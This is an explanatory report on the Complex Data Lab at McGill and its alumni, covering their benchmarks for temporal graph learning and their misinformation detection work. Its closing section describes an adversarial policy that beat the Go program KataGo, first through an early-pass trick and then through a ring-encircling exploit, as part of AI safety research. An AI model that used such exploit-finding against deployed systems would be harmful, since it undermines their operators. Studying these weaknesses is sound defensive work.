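# Reihaneh Rabbany's students and the alumni of McGill's Complex Data Lab

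## The lab, and who counts as its alumni

Reihaneh Rabbany heads the Complex Data Lab at McGill University in Montreal. The lab builds methods for analysing networks, many of which change over time, and applies them to problems such as online misinformation and human trafficking. Mila's *Reihaneh Rabbany* profile describes her as an assistant professor in McGill's School of Computer Science and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

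Rabbany took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology in Iran, then a master's and a doctorate at the University of Alberta, according to the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship's *Reihaneh Rabbany* page. The Centre also lists her as a researcher. After Alberta she held a postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to McGill. She became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018, a post funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and her appointment was renewed in 2023, according to CIFAR's *Reihaneh Rabbany* page. In April 2025 she took part in the Singapore Conference on AI, an international meeting on AI safety research, according to SCAI's *Reihany RABBANY* (2025) page.

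Rabbany's influence on the people who passed through the lab is harder to establish than the facts of her own career, and it involves three claims. The first is that the lab trained them, meaning that they completed a research degree under her supervision and learned there the kind of work they went on to do. The second is that one of them, Kellin Pelrine, moved from the lab into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The third is that people elsewhere adopted the lab's way of working with political scientists. All three depend on who counts as a member of the lab.

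### What the lab works on

A graph is a set of nodes V and a set of edges E ⊆ V × V, each joining two nodes. The nodes might be people and the edges their messages. In a temporal graph, the nodes and edges have times attached. Huang (2024), in *Towards Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, a doctoral thesis from the lab, distinguishes two ways to represent one. The first is a sequence of snapshots, G₁ to G_T, taken at regular intervals such as once a week. The second is a stream of events, each a triple (s, d, t) of source, destination and time. Snapshots lose the order of events within each interval, which hardly matters for weekly voting patterns but matters a good deal for payments.

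A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scoring rules on which researchers compare their methods. Huang points to ImageNet, the computer vision benchmark, as an example of how a shared benchmark can speed up a field. A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat to justify its complexity. For a weather model, one baseline is to predict that tomorrow will be like today, which is surprisingly hard to beat.

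Misinformation detection uses software to judge whether a claim, post or source is false or unreliable. Often there is no clear yes-or-no answer. *Ambiguity-Aware Evaluation for Automated Fact-Checking*, which Mila lists among Rabbany's publications, tested a fact-checking system on five benchmarks and found that many claims were too vague to settle, most often because they gave no timeframe. On several of the benchmarks, most of the correct verdicts were based on unsound reasoning. The system's confidence also rose when its evidence conflicted.

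Some of these interests are older than the lab. The selected papers on Rabbany's homepage include work from 2015 and 2017 with Osmar Zaïane on comparing ways of dividing a network into communities, and a 2018 paper with David Bayani and Artur Dubrawski on finding connections between pieces of evidence in trafficking cases. A student who came to work on trafficking was therefore joining research Rabbany had already begun.

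*CrediBench* (2025) most clearly combines the work on networks with the work on misinformation. It treats websites as nodes and the links between them as edges, and uses both the links and the text of the pages to estimate how credible a source is. Its snapshot of the web from December 2024 has 45 million nodes and a billion edges. More recent projects have moved further from these subjects. For *ToxiSight*, ten professional moderators worked through 60,000 lines of video game chat, and the researchers took the moderators' hesitations and changes of mind as signs that the categories themselves were unclear. In several other recent papers, researchers use language models to simulate groups of people and examine when such simulations should be trusted at all.

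### Supervision and looser ties

In this report, an alumnus of the lab is someone who completed a master's or doctoral thesis that Rabbany supervised alone or co-supervised with another professor, whichever university or department awarded the degree. Current students don't count, and neither do people who were only postdocs, interns, visitors or co-authors.

This is narrower than the institutions' own usage. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the Complex Data Lab describes itself as a group of faculty, researchers and students from McGill, the Université de Montréal and Mila. Mila also uses "alumni" loosely. Its *Shenyang Huang* page lists Huang, who has finished his doctorate, as a "Collaborating Alumni". In September 2025, its *Reihaneh Rabbany* profile gave the same label to someone from the University of Mannheim who was listed under current students.

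Mila lists 27 current students for Rabbany, but only 13 are master's or doctoral students. The rest are postdocs, interns, visiting and collaborating researchers, and an undergraduate. Nine of the 27 have someone else listed as principal supervisor. Counting everyone on such a list as trained by Rabbany would roughly double her record.

Sole supervision is the best formal evidence of influence, since one professor is responsible for the whole thesis. Even then, Rabbany may not have done all the teaching, because newcomers to the lab evidently learn partly from people a few years ahead of them. Huang's website lists interns he mentored, including Emma Kondrup, Sebastian Sabry and Shahrad Mohammadzadeh, who all later became Rabbany's students.

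Co-supervisors share the credit for a student, and a title page doesn't show how much each contributed. Acknowledgements help a little. In *Anomaly Detection in Cryptocurrency Networks and Beyond*, a thesis in electrical and computer engineering, Poursafaei (2022) thanks Zeljko Zilic for "his insights and support". Poursafaei thanks Rabbany at much greater length, mentioning "constant guidance", calling her "a role model and a great mentor", and crediting their meetings with shaping Poursafaei's academic vision. Students are polite to supervisors in print, so praise alone is weak evidence. Warmer thanks to one of two supervisors in the same acknowledgements are somewhat better evidence, and here the warmer thanks go to Rabbany.

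Contribution statements, even read alongside the author list, don't always show who supervised a student. For each of the three earliest papers in his thesis, Huang reports that he developed the method himself and that Rabbany and his co-supervisor, Guillaume Rabusseau, "provided feedback and guidance on the project". For a later paper, he uses almost the same words to describe both supervisors and two outside professors, Jure Leskovec and Michael Bronstein.

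A postdoc already has a doctorate, so time in the lab can show at most that Rabbany influenced the person's later direction. Internships may last only weeks. Julia Gastinger was an intern under Huang's mentorship in April and May 2024 and became co-first author of a large benchmark paper that year. She is an important collaborator, but the lab can hardly be said to have trained her. Co-authorship is even weaker evidence of training. In *Current Research*, Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal who has co-supervised several of Rabbany's students, lists papers "with the Complex Data Lab", including one that Rabbany did not co-author.

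### The sixteen

In early 2026 Rabbany's homepage listed sixteen alumni, four doctoral and twelve master's, with their theses. The table follows her list, with two long thesis titles shortened. McGill's thesis repository confirms the titles and supervisors for Huang, Poursafaei and Jacob Danovitch. Both of Danovitch's supervisors approved his thesis, *Design Space Exploration of Graph Neural Networks for Inductive Link Prediction* (2023).

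| Name | Degree | Years | Co-supervisor | Thesis | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang (Andy) Huang | PhD | 2019–2025 | Guillaume Rabusseau | Towards Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs | Postdoc, Oxford |
| Kellin Pelrine | PhD | 2020–2025 | Jean-François Godbout | Towards Artificial Intelligence Assistants for the Information Ecosystem | Research scientist, FAR.AI |
| Pratheeksha Nair | PhD | 2020–2025 | None | Learning from Weak Supervision: Insights from Human Trafficking Detection | Research associate, Mila |
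| Farimah Poursafaei | PhD | 2020–2022 | Zeljko Zilic | Anomaly Detection in Cryptocurrency Networks and Beyond | AI model validator, BNP Paribas (after a postdoc and an engineering post, 2022–2025) |
| Elahe Kooshafar | MSc | 2022–2025 | None | Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods | Not given |
| Sahar Shayegan | MSc | 2022–2025 | Isar Nejadgholi | Learning Political Ideologies in Ambiguous Contexts Using Language and Graph-Based Representations | Machine learning scientist, Veris AI |
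| Soroush Omranpour | MSc | 2022–2025 | Guillaume Rabusseau | Higher Order Transformers With Kronecker-Structured Attention | Not given |
| Jacob Danovitch | MSc | 2020–2023 | Fernando Diaz | Design Space Exploration of Graph Neural Networks for Inductive Link Prediction | Data and applied scientist, Microsoft |
| Maricarmen Arenas | MSc, HEC Montréal | 2020–2023 | Golnoosh Farnadi | Social Media as a Vector for Escort Ads | Not given |
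| Gabrielle Desrosiers-Brisebois | MSc in political science, Université de Montréal | 2020–2023 | Jean-François Godbout | Twitter and Social Bots: An Analysis of the 2021 Canadian Election | Not given |
| Albert Orozco Camacho | MSc | 2019–2023 | None | A Study of Social Media Trolls via Graph Representation Learning | PhD student, Mila and Université de Montréal |
| Anne Imouza | MSc in political science, Université de Montréal | 2020–2022 | André Blais | The Impact of Social Bots on Public COVID-19 Perceptions | PhD student in political science, McGill |
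| Charlotte Ding | MSc | 2019–2021 | None | Epidemiological Modelling of a Pandemic Using Mobility Networks | Software development engineer, Expedia |
| Aayushi Kulshrestha | MSc | 2018–2021 | None | Detection of Organized Activity in Online Escort Advertisements | Software engineer (machine learning), Google |
| Junhao Wang | MSc | 2018–2021 | None | Combating Online Misinformation by Detecting Organized Groups on Social Media | Machine learning researcher, Microsoft Research |
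| Liheng Ma | MSc | 2018–2020 | Adriana Romero | Graph Attention Networks with Auxiliary Positional Embedding Models | PhD student in electrical and computer engineering, McGill |

Ten of the sixteen had a second supervisor, and eight different colleagues filled that role. Nair was the only doctoral student Rabbany supervised alone. Rabbany co-supervised Huang and Pelrine, the two whose later work has most to do with the lab's reputation, so saying she trained them is too strong if it means she did it alone.

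Judging by their titles, six of the theses deal with politics, misinformation, bots or trolls online, and three with trafficking or escort advertisements. Five are mainly about machine learning methods, mostly for graphs. The other two apply network analysis to cryptocurrency fraud and to epidemics.

Rabbany lists a next position for twelve of the sixteen. Six went to companies, five to universities or research institutes, and one, Pelrine, to FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation. Three of the five at universities or institutes were starting doctorates. The six at companies include Poursafaei, whose listed position is at BNP Paribas but who first spent three more years at Mila and McGill. Counting first positions after the degree instead would give five at companies and six at universities or institutes. The four with no listed position are all master's graduates, and they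 may have had jobs that Rabbany doesn't list.

Rabbany's homepage lists Charlotte Ding's next job as Expedia, while McGill University's *Reihaneh Rabbany* page lists her as a software developer at Amazon Web Services. Neither page dates the job, and she may well have held both, one after the other. The number of alumni in companies is the same either way, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry. McGill's page names Ding as the only past student, so it is a much poorer guide to the lab's alumni than Rabbany's own.

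A list like this records where each person was at one moment, so someone who left Google after a year would still appear as having gone there. It also leaves out anyone who started a degree with Rabbany but quit or changed supervisor, so readers can't calculate a completion rate from it.

It also can't show what these people would have done without her. For Huang, we can at least guess. He was already a McGill undergraduate, and his publication list includes work with Rabusseau and Joelle Pineau from 2018, the year before he began his doctorate. He would probably have become a machine learning researcher anyway. But those first papers were about continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without erasing the old ones. His first paper with Rabbany, in 2020, was about networks that change over time, and so is most of his work since.

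## Shenyang Huang and the testing of predictions about changing networks

In 2020 Huang published *Laplacian Change Point Detection for Dynamic Graphs* with Rabbany, Rabusseau and Yasmeen Hitti. They aimed to find when a network's structure changes abruptly. Their method uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are linked and how many links each node has.

Much of his later work with the lab concerns a different problem, dynamic link prediction, which means using everything that happened in a temporal graph before time t to predict whether node s will link to node d at time t. A shop might use this to predict which product a customer will buy next, or an airport to predict whether a route will run tomorrow. A method that always predicted a link would get every true link right, so researchers also test methods on negative samples, which are pairs with no link at time t that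 the method has to reject. Until 2022, most researchers treated the choice of these pairs as a minor detail.

### Why memory looked so good

By then the best neural methods had near-perfect scores on most of the standard datasets. That seemed odd, because link prediction was still hard on networks that don't change, which ought to be easier to predict. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022), Poursafaei, Huang, Pelrine and Rabbany suspected that the tests were responsible. Poursafaei and Huang shared first authorship.

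They built a deliberately crude baseline, EdgeBank, which stores every pair of nodes that has ever had a link and predicts links only for those pairs. It has no parameters to train. A second version keeps only the pairs linked during a recent window of time, equal in length to the test period.

The usual way to make a negative sample was to take a true link, keep its source and time, and pick a new destination at random. Most real networks are sparse, so the random pair has rarely been linked before, and EdgeBank rejects it automatically. Random negatives also make a rather useless test. Poursafaei and colleagues point out that predicting that no plane will fly between the north and south poles this week is much less practical than predicting whether a regular commuter flight will be cancelled.

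They proposed two harder kinds of negatives. Historical negatives are pairs that were linked during the training period but aren't now. Inductive negatives are pairs that were first linked during the test period but aren't linked now, so a method can't have learned their pattern in training.

Suppose the links ab, bc and ac have already appeared in a small network, and the next links to appear are ab and cd. EdgeBank correctly predicts ab but misses cd, which has not appeared before. If the negatives are the random pairs ae and de, EdgeBank rejects both and scores 3/4. If they are the historical pairs bc and ac, it wrongly accepts both and scores 1/4. Tossing a coin would average 1/2, so changing only the negatives takes EdgeBank from better than chance to worse.

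The real experiment covered 13 datasets and five neural methods, with five runs of each. Six of the datasets were new to this kind of test, including United Nations votes, agricultural trade between countries, and a network of Canadian members of parliament from Huang's 2020 paper. The main measure was AU-ROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen true link a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A perfect method scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. (In the small example above, EdgeBank's AU-ROC also comes to 3/4 and 1/4.)

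The table gives some of the results for the UN Trade dataset and for LastFM, a record of which songs people played. CAWN and TGN are both neural methods. CAWN follows short walks through a node's past links, and TGN keeps a running memory for each node.

| Dataset | Method | Random negatives | Historical negatives | Inductive negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | CAWN | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
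| LastFM | TGN | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LastFM | EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| LastFM | EdgeBank, recent window | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| UN Trade | CAWN | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| UN Trade | TGN | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| UN Trade | EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| UN Trade | EdgeBank, recent window | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

On LastFM, CAWN fell from first place under random negatives to last under historical ones. EdgeBank beat four of the five neural methods under random negatives, but its unlimited version dropped to chance level under historical ones.

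On UN Trade, the windowed version's score instead rose from 0.67 to 0.81, ahead of every neural method, probably because the trade network is dense. Random pairs of countries have often traded recently, whereas many of the historical pairs had stopped trading before the window began. Under historical negatives, the windowed version came first or tied for first on five of the 13 datasets. Whether historical negatives are harder than random ones therefore depends on the method.

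Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. The methods whose predictions most resembled EdgeBank's tended to lose the most under the new negatives, which fits the idea that they were mostly memorising, but that pattern comes from only five methods. The Social Evo. dataset had so few inductive pairs that about 85% of the supposedly inductive negatives were random, so the small drop in scores there means little. The authors also note that they tested only on nodes already present in training.

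The central finding has held up in a separate comparison. *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) reports that, on one dataset with historical negatives, TGN scored 0.800 and EdgeBank 0.054. The testing procedure was still in use in October 2026, when *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) reported results for random, historical and inductive negatives. That paper took the procedure from DyGLib, a code library by another group, so the procedure spread partly through other people's software.

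Rabbany was the only professor on the 2022 paper, and the other three authors were all her doctoral students. Rabusseau, Huang's co-supervisor, was not an author. Of all Huang's work, this paper is the best evidence that Rabbany's lab in particular shaped how he thinks about testing.

### The Temporal Graph Benchmark

Poursafaei and Huang then built the much larger Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB). This time Rabusseau joined them, along with outside researchers including Leskovec at Stanford and Bronstein at Oxford. In *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023) released nine datasets, seven of them new. Five are for link prediction and cover Wikipedia edits, Amazon reviews, cryptocurrency transfers, Reddit replies and flights. The flight network has 67 million links.

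TGB also changed the scoring. Earlier tests set one negative against each true link, but a shop recommending a product has to choose among thousands. In TGB a method ranks the true destination against many false ones, half of them historical and half random where the data allow. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/n) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankₙ)

If three true links rank 1st, 4th and 10th in their lists, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45. The score depends heavily on the top of the list, so moving a link from 2nd place to 1st adds more than moving it from last place to 2nd.

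With this scoring, methods that had looked alike came apart. Part of the explanation is what the 2022 paper had named the surprise index, the share of links in the test period that never appeared in training:

surprise = |E_test \ E_train| / |E_test|

The surprise index is 0.108 for the Wikipedia edits and 0.987 for the Amazon reviews. CAWN scored 0.711 on the first and 0.193 on the second, while GraphMixer, another neural method, went from 0.118 to 0.521. The two datasets use different numbers of negatives, so the raw scores aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain why the ranking reversed. Windowed EdgeBank scored 0.571 on Wikipedia and 0.025 on Amazon, as expected of a method that can only predict links that have already occurred.

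On cryptocurrency transfers, windowed EdgeBank nearly tied with TGN, the best neural method there (0.580 against 0.586). On flights it scored far below TGN (0.387 against 0.705), even though only about 2% of the test links were new. Presumably many of the negatives were old routes too, so a list of old routes didn't help much in telling them from the real links.

Simple methods did best on the other four datasets. These are for a different task, node affinity prediction, which means forecasting how a node will divide its activity, such as how often a listener will play each genre of music over the next week. NDCG@10 compares the order of the predicted top ten with the real order.

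| Dataset | Repeat the last value | Moving average | TGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between countries | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.374 |
| Music genres | 0.357 | 0.509 | 0.367 |
| Reddit communities | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.315 |
| Cryptocurrency tokens | 0.430 | 0.508 | 0.169 |

The gap on trade is very large, but Huang and colleagues tried only two neural methods on this task, TGN and DyRep, because most of the others were built for predicting links and were difficult to adapt. The results show that these two did poorly in 2023, not that neural methods can't do the task. All the scores above are likewise limited to the methods tested then. TGB has a public leaderboard open to newer methods, and the 2023 scores don't show which method is best today.

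Gastinger, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a sequel, *TGB 2.0*, which added eight datasets with different types of link. The datasets have up to 53 million links each, and every link has a source, a relation, a target and a time. In a record of political events, for example, the relation might be a threat or an offer of talks. They found that random negatives were again too easy, this time because many were the wrong type of thing, so on the larger datasets they sampled negatives to match the type of link or node.

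A rule that predicts the recurrence of past events beat the best neural method on one large set of political events, 0.211 to 0.187. Gastinger had introduced that rule in an earlier paper with co-authors from outside the lab, so the lab wasn't alone in showing the value of simple baselines. Neural methods won on other datasets, sometimes by a lot. On a month of activity from the software site GitHub, a neural method that uses link types scored 0.731 against EdgeBank's 0.449, but it needed 185 gigabytes of memory and couldn't run on any of the other three datasets of the same kind. EdgeBank was the only method that finished on two of those three, including the largest.

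### Links that don't repeat

The use of historical negatives assumes that old links tend to come back. Yi, Peng and colleagues (2025), half of them at Renmin University of China, objected in *TGB-Seq Benchmark* that in many applications they don't. People rarely review the same restaurant twice or follow someone they already follow. In such a network, a method can reject every historical negative just by learning that links don't repeat. The researchers also argued that the older datasets contain so many repeated links that methods can score well mostly by memorizing them, even with the harder negatives.

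Their eight datasets contain few or no repeats, and they went back to using random negatives, 100 for each true link. CAWN's MRR was 88% on Wikipedia but 18% on a set of Google business reviews, where a method designed for recommendation scored 63%.

They also built a tiny test of whether methods can learn a sequence. One group of users picks items 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and another picks items 5 to 9 in order. Once a user has picked 0 to 3, the next item should be 4, not 9. All the temporal graph methods scored between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would give, and the recommendation method scored 100%. The temporal graph methods did poorly because the nodes have no features and both groups act at identical times, so a method that describes a node only by its features and the timing of its links computes the same description for items 4 and 9. Real data would usually offer some other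 clue, so the test shows a weakness in these methods more than it predicts how well they would perform.

The criticism seems right about the 2022 negatives but a little unfair to TGB. Two of TGB's five link datasets, the Amazon reviews and the Reddit replies, already consisted mostly of new pairs. But TGB didn't test whether a method could learn an order of events. Its simplest baseline, EdgeBank, also can't predict a pair it hasn't stored, as *Base3* (2025) points out. *Base3* compares it with PopTrack, an equally simple baseline that can predict new pairs because it favours destinations that are already popular.

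Huang and Rabusseau's next test, which they co-wrote, partly answered the question. *T-GRAB* (Dizaji, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial networks whose patterns the researchers know exactly. In one task, two fixed networks alternate, each lasting n steps. Copying the previous step gives the right answer except at a switch, so *T-GRAB* scores the switches separately. As n grew, many neural methods kept their overall scores but got worse at the switches, and by n = 32 EdgeBank was outperforming all of them. In another task, one node links at each step to whichever nodes were active a fixed number of steps earlier, and every method struggled when the delay was long. None of the 11 methods was best across the tasks.

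T-GRAB also avoids the dispute over how to choose negatives. It checks predictions for all the relevant pairs at each step, so nobody has to choose a sample. This is feasible with about 100 nodes but not with a million. T-GRAB doesn't include the shopping-style sequences that Yi and colleagues had complained about, and the paper presents it as a complement to that benchmark.

Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025), in *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, took the same diagnostic approach further, training more than 6,500 models to test which of eight basic network properties each of eight methods could learn. All eight methods learned that popular nodes attract more links, but none learned density, the share of possible links that exist. After the usual training, with one negative example for each true link, they predicted too many links by several orders of magnitude. A ranking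 score like MRR can't detect this error because it depends only on the order of the candidates. The error hardly matters for recommendations, but it would matter to anyone who needs to know how many flights there will be.

The eight methods also gave no extra weight to recent links. This is less damning than it sounds, because each link in the test appeared once, at a random time, so recency carried no information. Work by Filip Cornell and co-authors gives Hayes and colleagues a better reason for concern. It shows that simple rules favouring popular or recently active nodes can beat leading neural methods on several TGB datasets. Cornell's group also found that rankings against a sample of negatives can differ from rankings against all of them. This is a direct problem for TGB, which uses samples on its larger datasets to keep the computing manageable.

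### Oxford, and what came with him

Huang defended his thesis in January 2025 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford with Bronstein, who had co-authored TGB two years earlier. He was still listed at Oxford in a paper published in August 2026.

Huang continued to work on shared tools. *TGM* (2025), with Huang and J. Chmura as joint first authors, describes a software library that runs both snapshot methods and event-stream methods, which had usually needed separate code. On average it trains models 7.8 times faster than DyGLib. Speed affects the quality of tests, since several results are missing from TGB 2.0 only because a method ran out of time or memory.

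The August 2026 paper was the latest version of CrediBench, the lab's huge network of websites. Its task is to judge how credible a website is, whereas the rest of this work predicts the next link. Kondrup and colleagues (2025) found in *CrediBench* that a model using both the links and the text of the pages cut the average error in predicting expert credibility ratings from 0.162 to 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on a simpler yes-or-no task rose from 56% to 85%.

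The first result is better evidence about misinformation because it rests on ratings of 11,520 news sites. In the yes-or-no task, more than nine in ten of the sites come from lists made for detecting phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites, and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. Huang is the last author, usually the place of the senior researcher on a project, and the two first authors, Kondrup and Sabry, are former interns of his. Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine are also co-authors, so Huang continued to work with the lab after leaving it.

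Huang has also spent much time building a community around the subject. According to Huang, he helped organise workshops on temporal graph learning at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023, and at the data mining conference KDD in 2025. He also runs a weekly reading group and gave three lectures on the subject in a McGill course on network science in early 2025. The workshops covered more than the lab's own benchmarks. At the 2025 workshop, Cornell and co-authors presented a paper on whether tests of link prediction measure progress.

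Rabusseau contributed considerably to this work. He began working with Huang before Rabbany did, and he co-wrote the 2020 paper, TGM, both versions of TGB and, without Rabbany, T-GRAB. The interest in testing first appears in the 2022 paper, on which Rabbany was the only supervisor, but the two professors can fairly share the credit for what Huang built on it.

Poursafaei, the other first author of that paper, stayed in research for about three years after the doctorate and co-wrote both versions of TGB and *TGM* before joining BNP Paribas as an AI model validator. Validators at banks check models that other people have built, so the job sounds much closer to the 2022 paper than most industry jobs do, though the title alone doesn't show what Poursafaei does there.

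## Kellin Pelrine's path from misinformation to AI safety

Pelrine was the third doctoral student on the 2022 link prediction paper, but most of his research at McGill was on misinformation. He now leads the technical work of FAR.AI's Frontier Safety division, which looks for dangerous weaknesses in advanced AI systems and ways to guard against them.

Pelrine took master's degrees in economics at Yale and in applied mathematics at the University of Colorado Boulder, then co-founded three companies. According to his own older biography, he was chief technology officer of one of them, Stitch, while he was a doctoral student and a research advisor at FAR.AI. His doctorate under Rabbany and Godbout ran from 2020 to 2025.

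The Org, a directory of companies' staff, dates Pelrine's work at FAR.AI from December 2022. No other source gives the month, but it is plausible. The published version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists him under both FAR.AI and McGill. He therefore probably worked in both places for at least two years.

Pelrine did end up in AI safety, but "moved" is misleading because his work in the two fields overlapped, even in how his projects were funded and staffed. In the acknowledgements of his main 2023 misinformation paper, he and his co-authors thank Berkeley SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, for helping to connect collaborators and start the project.

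### Detectors that learned the date

Pelrine's first major paper with the lab, *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021), tested whether elaborate misinformation detectors were any better than ordinary language models. The researchers gave nine existing language models basic extra training on each dataset, without tuning the training settings, and compared them with the best published methods. Many of those methods also used information about who had shared or replied to a post, while the language models used only the text.

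The scores are macro F1. For each class, such as "false", precision P is the share of posts given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of posts deserving the label that get it. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table compares the best earlier methods with RoBERTa, the language model that did best overall. PHEME is a collection of tweets about news events, GossipCop and PolitiFact contain fact-checked articles and related tweets, and Twitter16 contains tweets about fact-checked stories.

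| Task | Best earlier method | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| PHEME, true or false | 82.5 | 93.2 |
| PHEME, true, false or unverified | 66.7 | 87.7 |
| The same three labels, tested on a new event | 51.3 | 29.0 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 92.8 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 86.7 |
| Twitter16, true or false | 75.9 | 95.7 |
| Twitter16, four classes | 92.4 | 84.8 |

The simple approach won several of these comparisons by a wide margin, but it did very badly on the new event. In that test, the models trained on four news stories and then judged tweets about a fifth, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. All nine models scored between 24 and 37. They had mostly learned the topics in their training data, which is little help in detecting rumours about breaking news.

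The more damaging result was that a classifier could score well on the datasets without seeing the text of the tweets. A tweet's identification number depends on when someone posted it, so its first few digits give a rough date. Pelrine and colleagues trained a standard classifier on those digits alone. On the Twitter15 dataset, which has four classes, guessing would score about 25. The classifier scored 80.1 using three digits, compared with 91.0 for the best published method. On Twitter16, the same method achieved state-of-the-art performance according to the abstract, but only came close according to the body of the paper.

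Individual words could also reveal whether a tweet was true or false. No true tweet in either dataset contained "Clinton" or "Trump". In Twitter16, the word "Steve" strongly suggested a tweet was false, because the dataset included a dozen exact copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs. The researchers suggested running the digit test on any new dataset and replacing the true tweets with others posted at about the same time as the false ones.

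Much the same argument appeared a year later in the EdgeBank paper. Pelrine worked on both papers, and Rabbany was the only professor on either. However, Danovitch shared first authorship of the 2021 paper, and it doesn't show which of the three had the idea.

### When a model should decline to judge

By 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was the obvious baseline. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) tested how well it could rate the truth of political statements. On LIAR, a standard dataset, its best version was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 62% for the previous published best. But one of the small language models the researchers trained reached 66.7%, so GPT-4's advantage on LIAR was slight.

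They also built a new dataset, LIAR-New, from 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined after most of GPT-4's training data ended. Anne Imouza and Camille Thibault did most of this work, including translating every statement into French by hand. Three people labelled each statement by whether anyone could check it as written, rating 927 "possible", 581 "hard" and 449 "impossible". For example, a claim that "the senator" said something is impossible to check without knowing which senator.

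The table gives macro F1 on the English statements. In the last column, GPT-4 could answer 0.5 to indicate uncertainty, and the score excludes those statements.

| Statements | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | GPT-4, allowed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 57.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Hard | 60.9 | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| Impossible | 71.5 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
| All | 64.0 | 68.8 | 76.8 |

RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could check, presumably because it had learned wording that tends to go with false claims in PolitiFact's files. GPT-4 did worse when there was less context, as a method that relies on knowledge should.

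Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If half-true statements count as true, about 85% of the statements are false, so a program that called everything false would be right more often than GPT-4, which scored 81.2%. That program's macro F1 would be only about 46. The 2021 paper is a good reason to make this comparison.

When allowed to decline, GPT-4 did so on 906 statements, including 306 of the 449 impossible ones. On LIAR, accuracy rose to 82.2%, but GPT-4 declined to judge nearly three-quarters of the statements. Pelrine and colleagues argued that a wrong verdict can do more harm than none, since people might believe it instead of checking for themselves.

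The results were also fragile. With the same yes-or-no question, accuracy on LIAR fell from 66.5% to 56.0% when the researchers switched to a later version of GPT-4. On the French statements, GPT-4's F1 fell from 68.8 to 61.8. The researchers suspected that the language changed what the model assumed, since "the president" probably means a different person in French.

Their broader argument was that no classifier will ever settle every claim, so a practical system has to identify the claims it can't settle and help people judge for themselves. Pelrine's thesis title mentions AI assistants, which seem a natural next step from the 2023 paper, though the title alone can't confirm that. This reading fits his statement that he wants AI to be a "transformatively positive force (instead of a potentially catastrophically negative one)" on people's ability to find reliable information and build knowledge.

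*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), which Mila lists among Pelrine's publications, gave physics students an AI "peer" and warned them that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. In a randomised trial with 165 students, those who discussed the relevant physics with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher afterwards than those who discussed the history of physics. The gain didn't seem to depend on whether the AI had been right. Rabbany and Godbout were co-authors.

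### Beating a superhuman Go program

The Go study has much less to do with the lab. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. One might expect this to expose its weaknesses, since a copy that found one would win.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's move in any position but had no access to its internal workings. It trained against weaker versions first and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained again.

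The second attack was more serious. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo rates such rings as almost impossible to capture until it is too late to save them. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. It won 95.7% of games against a version that examined 4,096 possibilities per move, which was already much stronger than the best humans, and 72% against one that examined ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it.

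Pelrine showed that a person could use the attack. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), he studied the adversary's games, learned its strategy and repeatedly beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, as PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reported. He was already one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*. Even the best professionals can't normally beat these programs, so his skill alone wouldn't have been enough.

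The study matters for AI safety because it distinguishes how well a system performs on average from how badly it can fail when someone looks for its weaknesses. A later study that Pelrine co-authored tested three defences for Go programs. The defences worked against the known attacks, but the researchers then found new attacks that defeated them.

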